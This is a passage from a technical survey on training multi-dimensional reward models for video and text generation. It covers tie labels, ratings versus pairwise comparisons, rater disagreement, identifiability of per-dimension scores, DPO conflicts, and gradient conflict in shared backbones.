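Adding the tie model fixes much of this. Accuracy with ties rises by 8.2 points on visual quality and 5.2 on motion quality, while accuracy without ties stays about the same. Text alignment, which has the fewest ties of the three, gains only half a point. Overall accuracy with ties rises by 0.3 points, so a developer who tested only the overall score would have seen little reason to collect ties.

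The table shows one result per loss, so differences of about a point could be noise, but the large changes are probably real. They don't carry over to GenAI-Bench, where all three versions score within a point of each other. GenAI-Bench consists mostly of short clips from older generators and has only overall labels. The released VideoReward also has a separate token for each dimension, which is why its scores differ slightly.

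Tie labels help only if the two videos really are about equal in quality. Lian and colleagues argue that two videos that both pass can count as a tie on some dimensions, but two that both fail usually can't, because one body may be far more deformed than the other. They trained a generator against each of three reward models and measured how realistic its people looked on VBench-2.0, a benchmark for video generators. The score was 0.869 with a plain Bradley–Terry reward model, 0.900 with one that also trained on pairs of passing videos as ties, and 0.870 with one that added 150,000 pairs of failing videos. The last model also used a different loss formula, so the extra pairs may not fully explain its lower score. VideoReward doesn't have this problem, because its annotators looked at both videos before calling them equal.

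Videos that pass aren't always equal in quality either. Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two of them could still differ noticeably. If they could, as seems likely for beauty, the developer shouldn't treat the pair as a tie.

### When ratings are the better choice

Comparisons don't always outperform ratings as they did in VideoReward. *HelpSteer2-Preference* ran a similar test for text, with ratings and comparisons of the same answers, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. A plain Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the loss counted "much better" three times as much as "slightly better". The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show that either format is better. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7, so the two formats probably contain somewhat different information.

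Ratings are clearly better when a developer needs an absolute threshold, such as to remove every training video with a text alignment score below 3. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the model trained on ratings gave scores that mostly stayed within the scale from 0 to 4, where each number has a defined meaning. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and the paper's best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

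Ratings also make it easier to combine data from many sources. If one dataset compares old videos only with each other, and another does the same for new videos, no label shows whether the new videos are better than the old ones. Ratings can show this if annotators used the same standard in both datasets. If the annotators of the new videos were stricter, the model will learn to score new videos too low.

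The same trade-off appears when an AI model provides the labels. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether video generators predict plausible outcomes, compared AI judges with people. The best judge that compared videos in pairs agreed with people on 74% of pairs, excluding ties, which was more than any judge that scored videos one at a time. The paper still recommends scoring videos one at a time to train reward models, because those scores are better calibrated.

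Training on ratings may also be less sensitive to noise than training on pairs. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, found that adding noisier samples reduced accuracy much more for pairwise training. But their data come from Video-Bench, where annotators rated single videos, so the pairs presumably came from comparing ratings. Accuracy might have fallen less if people had compared the videos directly.

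### Does it help to keep the spread of raters' answers?

Suppose four raters give one video 2, 2, 4 and 4 for text alignment and give another video four 3s. Both average 3, but the raters disagree about the first video and agree about the second. If the model has a single score *s* for the dimension and uses squared error, it can't learn this difference, because

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s - z_i)^2 = n(s - \bar z)^2 + \text{constant},$$

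where the *z_i* are the ratings and *z̄* is their average. Training on all four ratings leads to the same best score as training on the average. Keeping the spread can only help if the model predicts a spread too, for example a probability for each rating from 1 to 5.

Zhai and colleagues remove most of the disagreement between raters before training, although they present their method as learning the distribution of human preferences over video. Video-Bench has four raters per video, so the data would allow them to learn that distribution. They call a sample consistent if all four ratings match, or if only one differs and is at most a point away from the most common rating. By this rule, 28.8% of samples are inconsistent on action and 42.9% on motion effects. They trained a scoring model on the consistent samples and replaced the labels of the inconsistent ones with its predictions.

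Each video then has a single target value, *y*, for each dimension. The loss adds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When the target is a single value, the squared version of this distance is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the model's prediction. The second term penalizes any spread at all, so a model trained this way learns to be certain, even about videos that divided the raters.

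Adding this loss raised accuracy with ties from 68.33% to 71.72% on motion effects and from 58.98% to 60.61% on action. The method doesn't keep the spread, so these gains don't show that keeping it helps. The evidence for the loss itself is also weak. The test set had only 100 pairs, and the two motion effects figures can't both be shares of the same 100 or fewer pairs unless they are averages over several runs.

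For text, there is better evidence that a model can predict disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a model that produces many possible scores for one answer. When Wang, He and colleagues compared these scores with repeated human ratings, the scores split into more separate groups as human disagreement grew. They also used the spread to reject uncertain judgments and to prefer answers whose score was reliably high, and reported better decisions in both cases. But this doesn't test whether raters' individual answers make better labels, because the model was trained on one value per attribute, not on several raters' answers. *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for images, also predicts a probability for each possible rating, but the paper states that this spread represents the model's uncertainty, not the observed spread of annotators' ratings.

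The spread of scores is hard to learn from comparisons alone. If the scores follow normal distributions, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't distinguish the two versions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by adding coarse labels such as good, normal and bad, which fix the scale.

A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether the target is one merged label or all the raters' answers. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses this design for rating the severity of cyberbullying, and scores each model on the majority label and on how well it predicts the full set of answers. VideoReward's original annotations would allow the same test for video, because they had three independent answers per sample before a reviewer settled the disagreements.

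## What a single overall label teaches about each dimension

Labelling every dimension is expensive, so many large preference datasets have only one overall label per pair. That label depends on everything the rater cared about. Without further labels or assumptions, a model can't learn the separate dimensions from overall labels, however many it has.

### Overall labels fix only the sum

Suppose that raters judge a video by adding up its scores on the separate dimensions, with a weight *w_i* for dimension *i*. If Δ*r_i* is A's margin over B on that dimension, the Bradley–Terry model gives

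$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i\Big).$$

Suppose all the weights are 1, and a model gives the dog-and-fence pair margins of +2 for visual quality, 0 for motion quality and −1 for text alignment. The sum is 1, so the model predicts that 73.1% of raters prefer A. A second model with margins of −1, 0 and +2 makes the same prediction, although it ranks the videos in the wrong order on both visual quality and text alignment. The two models have the same loss whatever the overall label is, so training can't favour the correct one.

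The same problem affects a whole dataset. Adding any function of the prompt and the video to the visual score and subtracting it from the text score leaves every sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Bradley–Terry comparisons determine the total score up to a constant, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* notes, but they don't determine how it divides among the dimensions.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give a more general version. Their model multiplies an answer's features by a matrix *V*, whose columns are the component scores, and then by a user's weights *w*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

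$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw,$$

so remixing the components and adjusting the weights to match changes no prediction. The team therefore interprets only the combined scores, never single columns of *V*. Their data even record which user gave each label, which is more than most datasets do.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which raters' attention varies and they sometimes fall back on a default choice. Many combinations of reward, attention and defaults fit the same comparisons equally well, so using a larger network or collecting more comparisons can't show which combination is correct.

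### What it takes to recover the dimensions

The problem disappears if the scores on each dimension come from another source. Overall labels are then good for learning how much each dimension counts. For example, if someone compares flats with known rents and floor areas, their choices show how much rent an extra square metre is worth to them. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes the standard model for such cases, in which the value of an object is the sum of one value per attribute. VisionReward similarly gets the attributes from annotators' yes/no answers and uses overall preferences to learn only the weights.

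The other approach, taken by Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, is to assume that the separate preferences are perpendicular directions in a language model's features. They subtracted the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's for 550,000 pairs of answers with overall labels. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and turned each direction into a head.

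An ordinary single head, trained on the same data, was right about 71% of the time on a test set with five attributes, but only 51% on user-friendliness. The best of the top 100 new heads reached 80% on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues found this head by checking all 100 against test examples with attribute labels, so finding it still required per-dimension labels. Luck alone doesn't explain the result, because with about 85 test examples, the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would reach roughly 64%.

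The overall labels also contribute less to these heads than the method's description suggests. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of their difference, but principal component analysis uses squares and products of the difference's components, so the sign cancels. The labels can affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts before the analysis. Most of the information about separate dimensions must therefore come from the pretrained features.

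### One update on the dog-and-fence pair

If a rater labels the pair "A wins", the push on each margin is that margin's weight times 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The table compares these pushes with those from separate labels.

| Dimension | Margin of A | Push from the overall label "A" | Push from a label on that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | +2 | +0.269 | +0.119 |
| Motion quality | 0 | +0.269 | 0 |
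| Text alignment | −1 | +0.269 | −0.269 |

Training on the overall label raises A's text margin, even though A's fence is the wrong colour. Training on a separate text label would lower the margin by the same amount. A model with a single head has no text margin, but the overall label can still lead it to reward fences of the wrong colour.

Over many labels, the error partly cancels. If the prediction of 73.1% is right, then 26.9% of raters choose B, and each of their labels pushes every margin down by 0.731. The average push is

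$$0.731 \times 0.269 - 0.269 \times 0.731 = 0.$$

Once the overall prediction is right, training no longer changes the text margin on average, even if that margin is badly wrong.

### When one dimension is already clear

Now suppose the visual margin is +6. The margins then sum to 5, so the model gives A a 99.3% chance of winning, and the push on every margin falls to 0.0067. A separate text label would still push the text margin by 0.269, about 40 times as hard. The model learns almost nothing more about motion and text from this pair because its predicted probability for the overall label is already close to 1.

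*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the general form of this problem and demonstrates it with a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position to separate them. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal position was enough, the network ignored the vertical one. A feature that a network learns quickly reduces the loss on every example that contains it, which leaves little gradient for slower features.

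The model still ranks the pair correctly, but this does harm later, when the model has to choose between two equally sharp videos from one generator that differ only in the fence.

### Does a model unlearn the losing dimension?

Jang and colleagues make a stronger claim about generators. They argue that when a losing image is better on one dimension, ordinary DPO forces the generator to unlearn what made it better. The clearest evidence for this comes from text. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, used DPO to train a chat model to be harmless, and then trained it further on pairs labelled for helpfulness:

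| Pairs in the second stage | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only pairs where the more helpful answer was not more harmless | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs where the more helpful answer was also more harmless | 91.0% | 43.4% |

The model did unlearn harmlessness, and it lost the most when it trained only on the conflicting pairs. These labels judge helpfulness rather than overall quality, but with either kind of label, the loss does nothing to preserve a dimension on which the preferred answer is worse. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) divides DPO data in much the same way, by whether the preferred output scores worse on a given criterion, and analyses the resulting drift as a balance of pressure and repair. That would explain why training on all pairs did less damage than training on the conflicting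 ones alone.

Jang and colleagues' own evidence for unlearning is weaker. They took pairs in which people had chosen the image with the lower aesthetic score, and checked which image had the higher implicit reward under each generator. The implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made an image. Its accuracy on aesthetics fell to 35% under ordinary DPO, and to 30% when DPO used only conflicting pairs. But because the two labels always disagree on these pairs, 35% accuracy on aesthetics is, apart from ties, the same as 65% accuracy on human choices, which DPO is supposed to improve. When the team measured generated images instead, ordinary DPO beat the untrained generator on aesthetics 62.6% of the time, so it hadn't unlearned aesthetics overall.

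A reward model with a single score can also do reasonably well on labels that conflict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) used a dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. They trained one model on each half and a third on all the labels, without recording which were for helpfulness and which for harmlessness. They measured each model's accuracy on helpfulness and how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

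| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but lost a good part of its resistance to jailbreaks. A developer can't tell from its single score whether a particular answer is harmful, though the model might be adequate if it were used only to predict labels from the same mixture.

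### Training with the outcome on every dimension

To avoid pushing a losing dimension the wrong way, Jang and colleagues developed Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO). It gives the generator an extra input, the outcome vector *γ*, which records who won on each dimension: +1 if the first image won, 0 for a tie and −1 if it lost. With our three dimensions, the dog-and-fence pair would have *γ* = (+1, 0, −1). If A has the overall win, the loss is

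$$L = -\log\sigma\big(R_{\gamma}(A)-R_{\gamma}(B)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R_{-\gamma}(B)-R_{-\gamma}(A)\big),$$

$$R_{\gamma}(x)=\beta\log\frac{p(x\mid c,\gamma)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)},$$

where *c* is the prompt, *p* is the probability under the generator in training, *p*_ref is the probability under a frozen copy, and *β* sets the strength of the preference. The first term trains the generator to favour A when the extra input is "win, tie, lose". The second trains it to favour B when the input is "lose, tie, win".

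In theory, the implicit reward *R_γ* then becomes the weighted sum of the dimension scores, with the sign reversed for each dimension that A lost. The margins of +2, 0 and −1 add up to 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 instead of 1, so a loss on text alignment no longer counts as evidence against the label. To generate an image after training, the user sets every dimension to "win", and the sampler steers away from what the generator would produce for "lose".

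The team compared the methods by using each one to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, on about 180,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained generator won against the untrained one, according to automatic scorers.

| Method and pairs | Aesthetic | CLIP | Average of six scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 62.6 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 84.1 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
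| MCDPO, random pairs | 91.8 | 57.6 | 81.1 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs | 57.0 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs | 83.2 | 56.0 | 77.0 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that conflicting pairs contain useful information. When training used the outcome on each dimension, conflicting pairs produced a much better generator than random pairs did under ordinary DPO. On random pairs, though, MCDPO leads removing the conflicts by only 2.4 points, and its CLIP score is 5.2 points lower. That comparison is a little unfair to MCDPO, because finding that many conflict-free pairs requires scoring the whole dataset and discarding 82% of it.

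Average scores rose from 66.7 with ordinary DPO to 81.1 with MCDPO, but better labels explain only part of that gain. When Jang and colleagues trained the same conditional design on human choices alone, it averaged 73.5. So nearly half of the gain came without labels for the other dimensions, probably from the new input, the extra training stage that prepares it, and the change in sampling.

Four of the five labels came from models that are also among the six scorers. MCDPO still had higher win rates than ordinary DPO on the two scorers that had no part in the labels, at 82.9 against 62.6 and 76.7 against 68.1. People who ranked images from five generators for 100 prompts also gave MCDPO the best mean rank, 2.14 against 3.28 for DPO. But these experiments tested image generators and their implicit rewards. None trained a separate reward model, so the results don't show how much more accurate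 such a model's scores would be with labels on each dimension.

### Dropping dimensions in training

MCDPO fixes the direction of each push, but it can still saturate because it adds the dimensions inside one σ. With a visual margin of 6 and a text margin of −1, the corrected sum is 6 + 1 = 7 and the push is only 0.0009.

Jang and colleagues address this by randomly setting some dimensions to "tie" during training. If visual quality is set to "tie" in this example, the sum falls to 1 and text alignment gets a push of 0.269 in the right direction. By default, they do this to CLIP 15% of the time and to the other model-scored dimensions 20% of the time, and they never do it to the human choice.

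Without dropping dimensions, the aesthetic win rate rose from 91.8 to 96.0 and the CLIP win rate fell from 57.6 to 49.2, slightly worse than the untrained generator. The average over all six scorers fell by only one point, so it would have hidden CLIP's decline. A 10% drop rate brought CLIP back to 55.6. Changing the rate for CLIP alone, from 0 to 20%, made almost no difference to its score. This fits the saturation explanation, since CLIP would benefit from dropping the easier dimensions rather than from dropping CLIP itself.

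The method also uses "tie" for missing labels, so the generator can't distinguish two equally beautiful images from two that nobody compared on beauty. Per-dimension training with separate losses needs neither workaround, because a large margin on one dimension doesn't weaken the training signal for another.

### When raters weigh the dimensions differently

So far, we have assumed that all raters use the same weights, but in practice the weights differ and usually aren't recorded in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the model. They proved that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output.

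For example, suppose a third video, C, is even blurrier than B and also has a red fence. Sixty percent of raters care most about picture quality and rank the videos A, B, C. The other 40% care most about the fence and rank them B, C, A.

| Video | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp, blue fence | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: blurry, red fence | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
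| C: very blurry, red fence | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer A to every other video, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have come first, even though nobody prefers C to B.

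*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the loss is at its minimum, the scores rank outputs by their average actual chance of winning. At that minimum, each output's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. An output with a higher score always has a higher average predicted chance, so it must also have a higher average actual chance. The paper notes that this rule favours outputs that most people find acceptable over outputs that divide people.

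The ranking also depends on how a dataset merges its labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that if it keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, training ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that the ranking also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

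None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% prefer A to B by 1 point and the 40% prefer B by 4. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 point, but the comparisons show only that 60% chose A. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons with hidden context. They also identify a case where comparisons are enough, when the raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Differences in weights generally break this condition, because a rater who cares about sharpness values all the sharp videos more. Squared-error training on ratings does recover the average, if people use the scale in the same way.

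The Borda result assumes that the model can give each output any score. A real reward model computes its scores from shared features, which can cause stranger errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with fixed features and a linear head, a model can rank one output above another even if every rater prefers the second. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

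How much this matters depends on how different the raters are. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 200 people's comparisons of chatbot answers. A single shared preference direction predicted about 67% of choices, and adding a separate term for each person changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. On synthetic data, in which two users gave opposite labels on 37% of pairs, one shared direction was right 52% of the time, and each user's own direction was right 91%. So the method can find strong differences between raters, although it could miss weaker ones in the real data. We don't have a comparable test for video.

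A developer can also check for hidden context without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They then measured how much of the total variation came from differences between answers instead of the spread within each answer's scores. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The drop shows that the combined labels mix different criteria, but it doesn't identify them.

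### Keeping only the pairs that agree

A simple alternative is to remove the conflicts before training. *Reward Consistency* keeps a pair only if the winning answer scores higher on every dimension. On HelpSteer2, this excludes the 40% of pairs in which the more helpful answer doesn't also win on harmlessness. Training only on pairs without conflicts kept the model harmless but raised its helpfulness win rate by only 7 points, compared with 36 for the full data (see the earlier table).

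Xu and colleagues recovered most of this loss by making new pairs. For each prompt, they generated eight more answers, scored them along with the original two, and chose the agreeing pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. Training on these pairs gave 84.4% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%, close to the 72.3% from the full original data. The large gap mattered on HelpSteer2, where choosing the agreeing pair with the largest gap gave a helpfulness win rate of 62.9%, compared with 55.0% for choosing an agreeing pair at random.

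*MIRA* applies a looser filter to video. It has one reward for visual quality and text alignment, one for consistent 3D geometry, and one for the movement of hands and scene. Each reward ranks the videos in a group. The preferred video is one that at least two rewards rank best and none ranks worst, and the reverse rule determines the rejected video. This keeps 71% of the data. Any two of the rewards agree on 61% to 63% of pairs, which implies that all three agree on only about 43%, so requiring all three to agree would probably have discarded far more.

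The filter improved all nine of *MIRA*'s measures. For example, FVD, where lower is better, was 177.5 with the filter, 187.2 without it, and 201.0 for a model with no preference training. But *MIRA* combines visual quality and text alignment into one reward, at a ratio of 4 to 1, before any voting, so a conflict like the one over the fence would never reach the filter.

Some of the discarded data would be useful. *GPDPO* (2026) points out that one output can beat another on every reward even when both are above their group's average on some rewards and below it on others. Suppose three answers score (6, 4), (5, 3) and (1, 8) on two rewards, so the averages are 4 and 5. Each answer is above average on one reward and below average on the other, but the first beats the second on both. *GPDPO* recovers such pairs without generating or scoring any new outputs.

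Even pairs with a real conflict can help if training takes the dimensions into account. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to label and trains on each objective separately. Conflicting pairs made up 29% to 44% of its choices on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. The paper compares the method with a version that replaced conflicting pairs, and concludes that informative conflicts are worth keeping.

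All of these experiments train generators. Agreeing pairs make sense there because the developer wants every dimension to improve, but a reward model also has to score outputs that are good on one dimension and bad on another. If the sharper video in every training pair also matched the prompt better, a model could get every label right using only sharpness. Separate labels for visual quality and text alignment wouldn't help, because they would be identical. A multi-dimensional reward model therefore needs conflicting pairs with a label for each dimension, even though the separate losses may then produce opposing gradients in the shared backbone.

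## How per-dimension training signals meet in shared parameters

Per-dimension training minimizes a weighted sum of the separate losses:

$$L = \sum_k \lambda_k L_k,$$

where *λ_k* is the weight of dimension *k*. The gradient of a loss lists how much the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and training moves the parameters against it. With three dimensions, three gradients add up to one update. They can reinforce each other or partly cancel, and one can be so large that the others hardly count.

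### The heads don't affect each other

Let *δ_k* be the derivative of *L_k* with respect to the score *s_k*. It is negative when the score should rise and positive when it should fall. Since *s_k* = *w_k* · *h*, the gradient for head *k* is *λ_k δ_k h*. No other dimension's label appears in it, so a label about the fence can't directly change the visual-quality head. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a language model with several heads, where each head gets gradients only from its own objective and the backbone accumulates gradients from all the heads.

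The dimensions' training signals therefore interact only through the backbone. *IntelliAsk* (2026) prevents this by freezing the backbone of a reward model for research questions, but the labels then can't improve the shared features.

### When two dimensions conflict in the backbone

Let *J* be the table of derivatives of the features with respect to the backbone's parameters, with one row per feature and one column per parameter. For one training example, dimension *k*'s gradient in the backbone is

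$$g_k = \delta_k J^\top w_k,$$

so the inner product of two dimensions' gradients is

$$g_j \cdot g_k = \delta_j\,\delta_k\; w_j^\top J J^\top w_k.$$

Two dimensions' gradients conflict when their inner product, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, is negative. A small gradient descent step that lowers one dimension's loss then raises the other's. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers both losses.

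The factor *δ_j δ_k* is positive when the labels push both scores in the same direction and negative when they push them in opposite directions. The remaining factor measures how closely the backbone ties the two scores together. It is positive when a backbone update that raises score *j* also raises score *k*. If all features were equally sensitive to the backbone's parameters and no two depended on the same ones, this factor would be proportional to *w_j* · *w_k*, which measures how similar the heads are. The formula also holds for a Bradley–Terry pair if A's margins replace the scores and the difference between the two videos' tables replaces *J*.

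| | Labels push A's margins the same way | Labels push A's margins opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| Similar heads | The dimensions help each other | Gradient conflict |
| Unrelated heads | Little effect | Little effect |
| Opposed heads | Gradient conflict | The dimensions help each other |

The table shows that a conflicting pair doesn't always produce gradient conflict. Suppose one head rewards stillness and the other rewards movement, so their weights are roughly opposite. When a still video wins on stability and loses on amount of movement, both labels train the backbone to separate still videos from moving ones.

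Training signals are most likely to interfere when two dimensions usually agree. Two heads that started with the same weights and always received the same labels would stay identical, so labels that agree on most examples should produce similar heads. Suppose the sharper video has also matched the prompt better in nearly every pair so far, and both heads now give video A from the dog-and-fence pair a margin of 1. The visual label pushes A's margin up by 0.269, and the text label pushes it down by 0.731. If the heads are identical, these combine in the backbone into a net downward push of 0.462 on both margins. This lowers A's visual margin, even though that margin already had the right sign.

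The same pair also helps to resolve the conflict by moving the visual head towards *h_A* − *h_B* and the text head away from it, which makes the two heads less alike. Whether they separate permanently depends on how many such pairs the data contain and on whether the features distinguish a red fence from a blue one.

This is a derivation for linear heads and a single example, not an experimental result. In a batch, gradients from different examples also interact. The factor *JJ*ᵀ can make heads that use different features affect each other, because one backbone parameter usually affects many features.

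### Measurements of gradient conflict

The measurement closest to this derivation comes from a model that scores generated images on perceptual quality and match to the prompt. *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recorded each loss's gradient with respect to the shared features in every training batch and found severe conflict on batches with complex prompts. With linear heads, that gradient is *δ_k w_k*, so the measurement corresponds to the formula above without *JJ*ᵀ.

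The same paper reports that quality and prompt match are strongly correlated across the dataset, mainly because modern generators score higher than early ones on both. The derivation predicts conflict when labels usually agree, as they do here, but the paper doesn't test whether the similarity of the heads caused the conflict.

Other models show much less conflict. *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for finding highlights in videos, compared the gradients of three losses by their cosine. This is the inner product divided by both lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The cosines were negative early in training and then settled near zero, and a method for removing conflict made little difference. *MoEMB* (2026) compared ten categories of tasks that share one representation of text and images. On a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (direct opposition), the average was 0.020 and the maximum was 0.112.

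*MoEMB* averaged the gradients within each category before comparing them, so its averages can hide conflict on single examples. *ORPG* (2026), a method for training on several rewards, found that individual updates can conflict even when the average cosine in their training step is positive. A single positive cosine can also hide conflict. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), gradients from different wordings of a task had consistently positive cosines but often had opposite signs on individual parameters.

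Sharing a backbone can make the gradients of different losses more similar in direction. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a fast video generator with two losses, one from a network that separates real videos from generated ones and one from a reward model. The cosine between their gradients in the generator was −0.06 when the reward model had its own backbone and 0.41 when both losses used the same backbone and internal representation of the video.

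Model size probably matters too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) trained single-score models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Models trained on only one kind of label scored well below chance on the other, but larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. We don't have comparable measurements for a video reward model with separate losses.

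A developer could collect them with little compute, because the gradient with respect to the features has only a few thousand numbers per dimension and doesn't require a backward pass through the backbone. Recording the inner products of these gradients separately for conflicting and agreeing pairs would test the claims in the table above.

### One dimension can dominate without any conflict

Gradients also differ in size. For the Bradley–Terry loss, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the length of the gradient at a linear head is

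$$\lVert \nabla_{w} L \rVert = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert,$$

where *m* is the winner's margin. The first factor is the model's error. The second is the distance between the two outputs' features, which has nothing to do with whether the model ranked them correctly. In the backbone, the same product gives an upper limit on the gradient up to a constant, if the features' sensitivity to the parameters varies smoothly.

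Xie and colleagues grouped pairs of chatbot answers on which the reward model had nearly the same error. Within each group, gradients were larger when the two answers' features were farther apart. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had both the closest features and the smallest gradients, probably because a correct answer and a wrong one can differ by a single step.

Two videos that differ only in the colour of a fence probably have similar features. Suppose pairs with a clear text winner have a feature distance of 2, and pairs with a clear visual winner have a distance of 10. With an error of 0.3 on each, the head gradients have lengths of 0.6 and 3. If the backbone gradients have the same lengths and are perpendicular, they don't conflict, but their sum has a length of 3.06. Many training runs shrink any gradient longer than a set limit, and a limit of 1 would cut the text part from 0.6 to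 0.2. The optimizer Adam partly corrects such differences by scaling each parameter's step to its recent gradients, but it can't rebalance two dimensions within a parameter they share.

To remove the effect of distance, Xie and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a running average of the feature distance divided by that pair's own distance. They call this NormBT. It costs almost nothing, since the model has already computed the features. They tested it with two language models and two datasets:

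| Model and training data | Reasoning accuracy, plain loss | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT | Average of four categories, plain loss | Average of four categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

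Reasoning improved by 3 to 8 points, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 in the last row. Without the running average, the average in the first row fell to 67.8.

NormBT would balance dimensions only to the extent that they learn from different pairs. On any one pair, every dimension has the same *h_A* − *h_B*, so the correction multiplies every dimension's loss by the same number. Gradients within a pair still differ in size because of the errors, the loss weights *λ_k* and the length of each head's weight vector, since a longer vector sends a larger gradient into the backbone. With squared-error loss, feature distance doesn't matter but the rating scale does, because doubling every rating on one dimension would double its errors once the head had adjusted.

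### Changing the weights

The simplest remedy is to choose the weights *λ_k* by hand and keep them fixed. If the backbone could fit every label, any positive weights would lead to the same best scores. In practice, its capacity and training time are limited, so the weights affect which errors training reduces most. They don't measure how much a user values each dimension. Finding good weights takes many training runs. For example, trying five values for each of two weights, with the third fixed, takes 25. *AutoScale* (2025) calls this the main open problem for fixed weights and proposes a way to find them within a single run.

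Uncertainty weighting learns the weights along with the model. For squared-error losses, it is equivalent to minimizing

$$\sum_k \big(e^{u_k} L_k - u_k\big),$$

where *u_k* is one extra parameter per dimension and *e*^*u_k* is the dimension's weight. The term −*u_k* stops the weight from shrinking to zero. For a given loss, the best weight is 1/*L_k*, so a dimension with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 4 and a dimension with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 1. This corrects for different rating scales and limits the damage from noisy labels. It also gives less weight to a dimension that is hard to learn but has good labels.

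Random weighting draws new weights at every step, for example from a normal distribution, and converts them to positive numbers. Over many steps, every dimension gets the same average weight, so the method is equal weighting with added noise. If a more complicated method can't beat random weights, its gains may not come from better balancing.

### Changing the gradients

PCGrad, from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with another:

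1. Compute each dimension's gradient separately.
2. For each gradient *g_i*, go through the other dimensions in random order. If its inner product with *g_j* is negative, replace *g_i* with

$$g_i - \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j,$$

which is perpendicular to *g_j*.

3. Add up the changed gradients and use the sum for the update.

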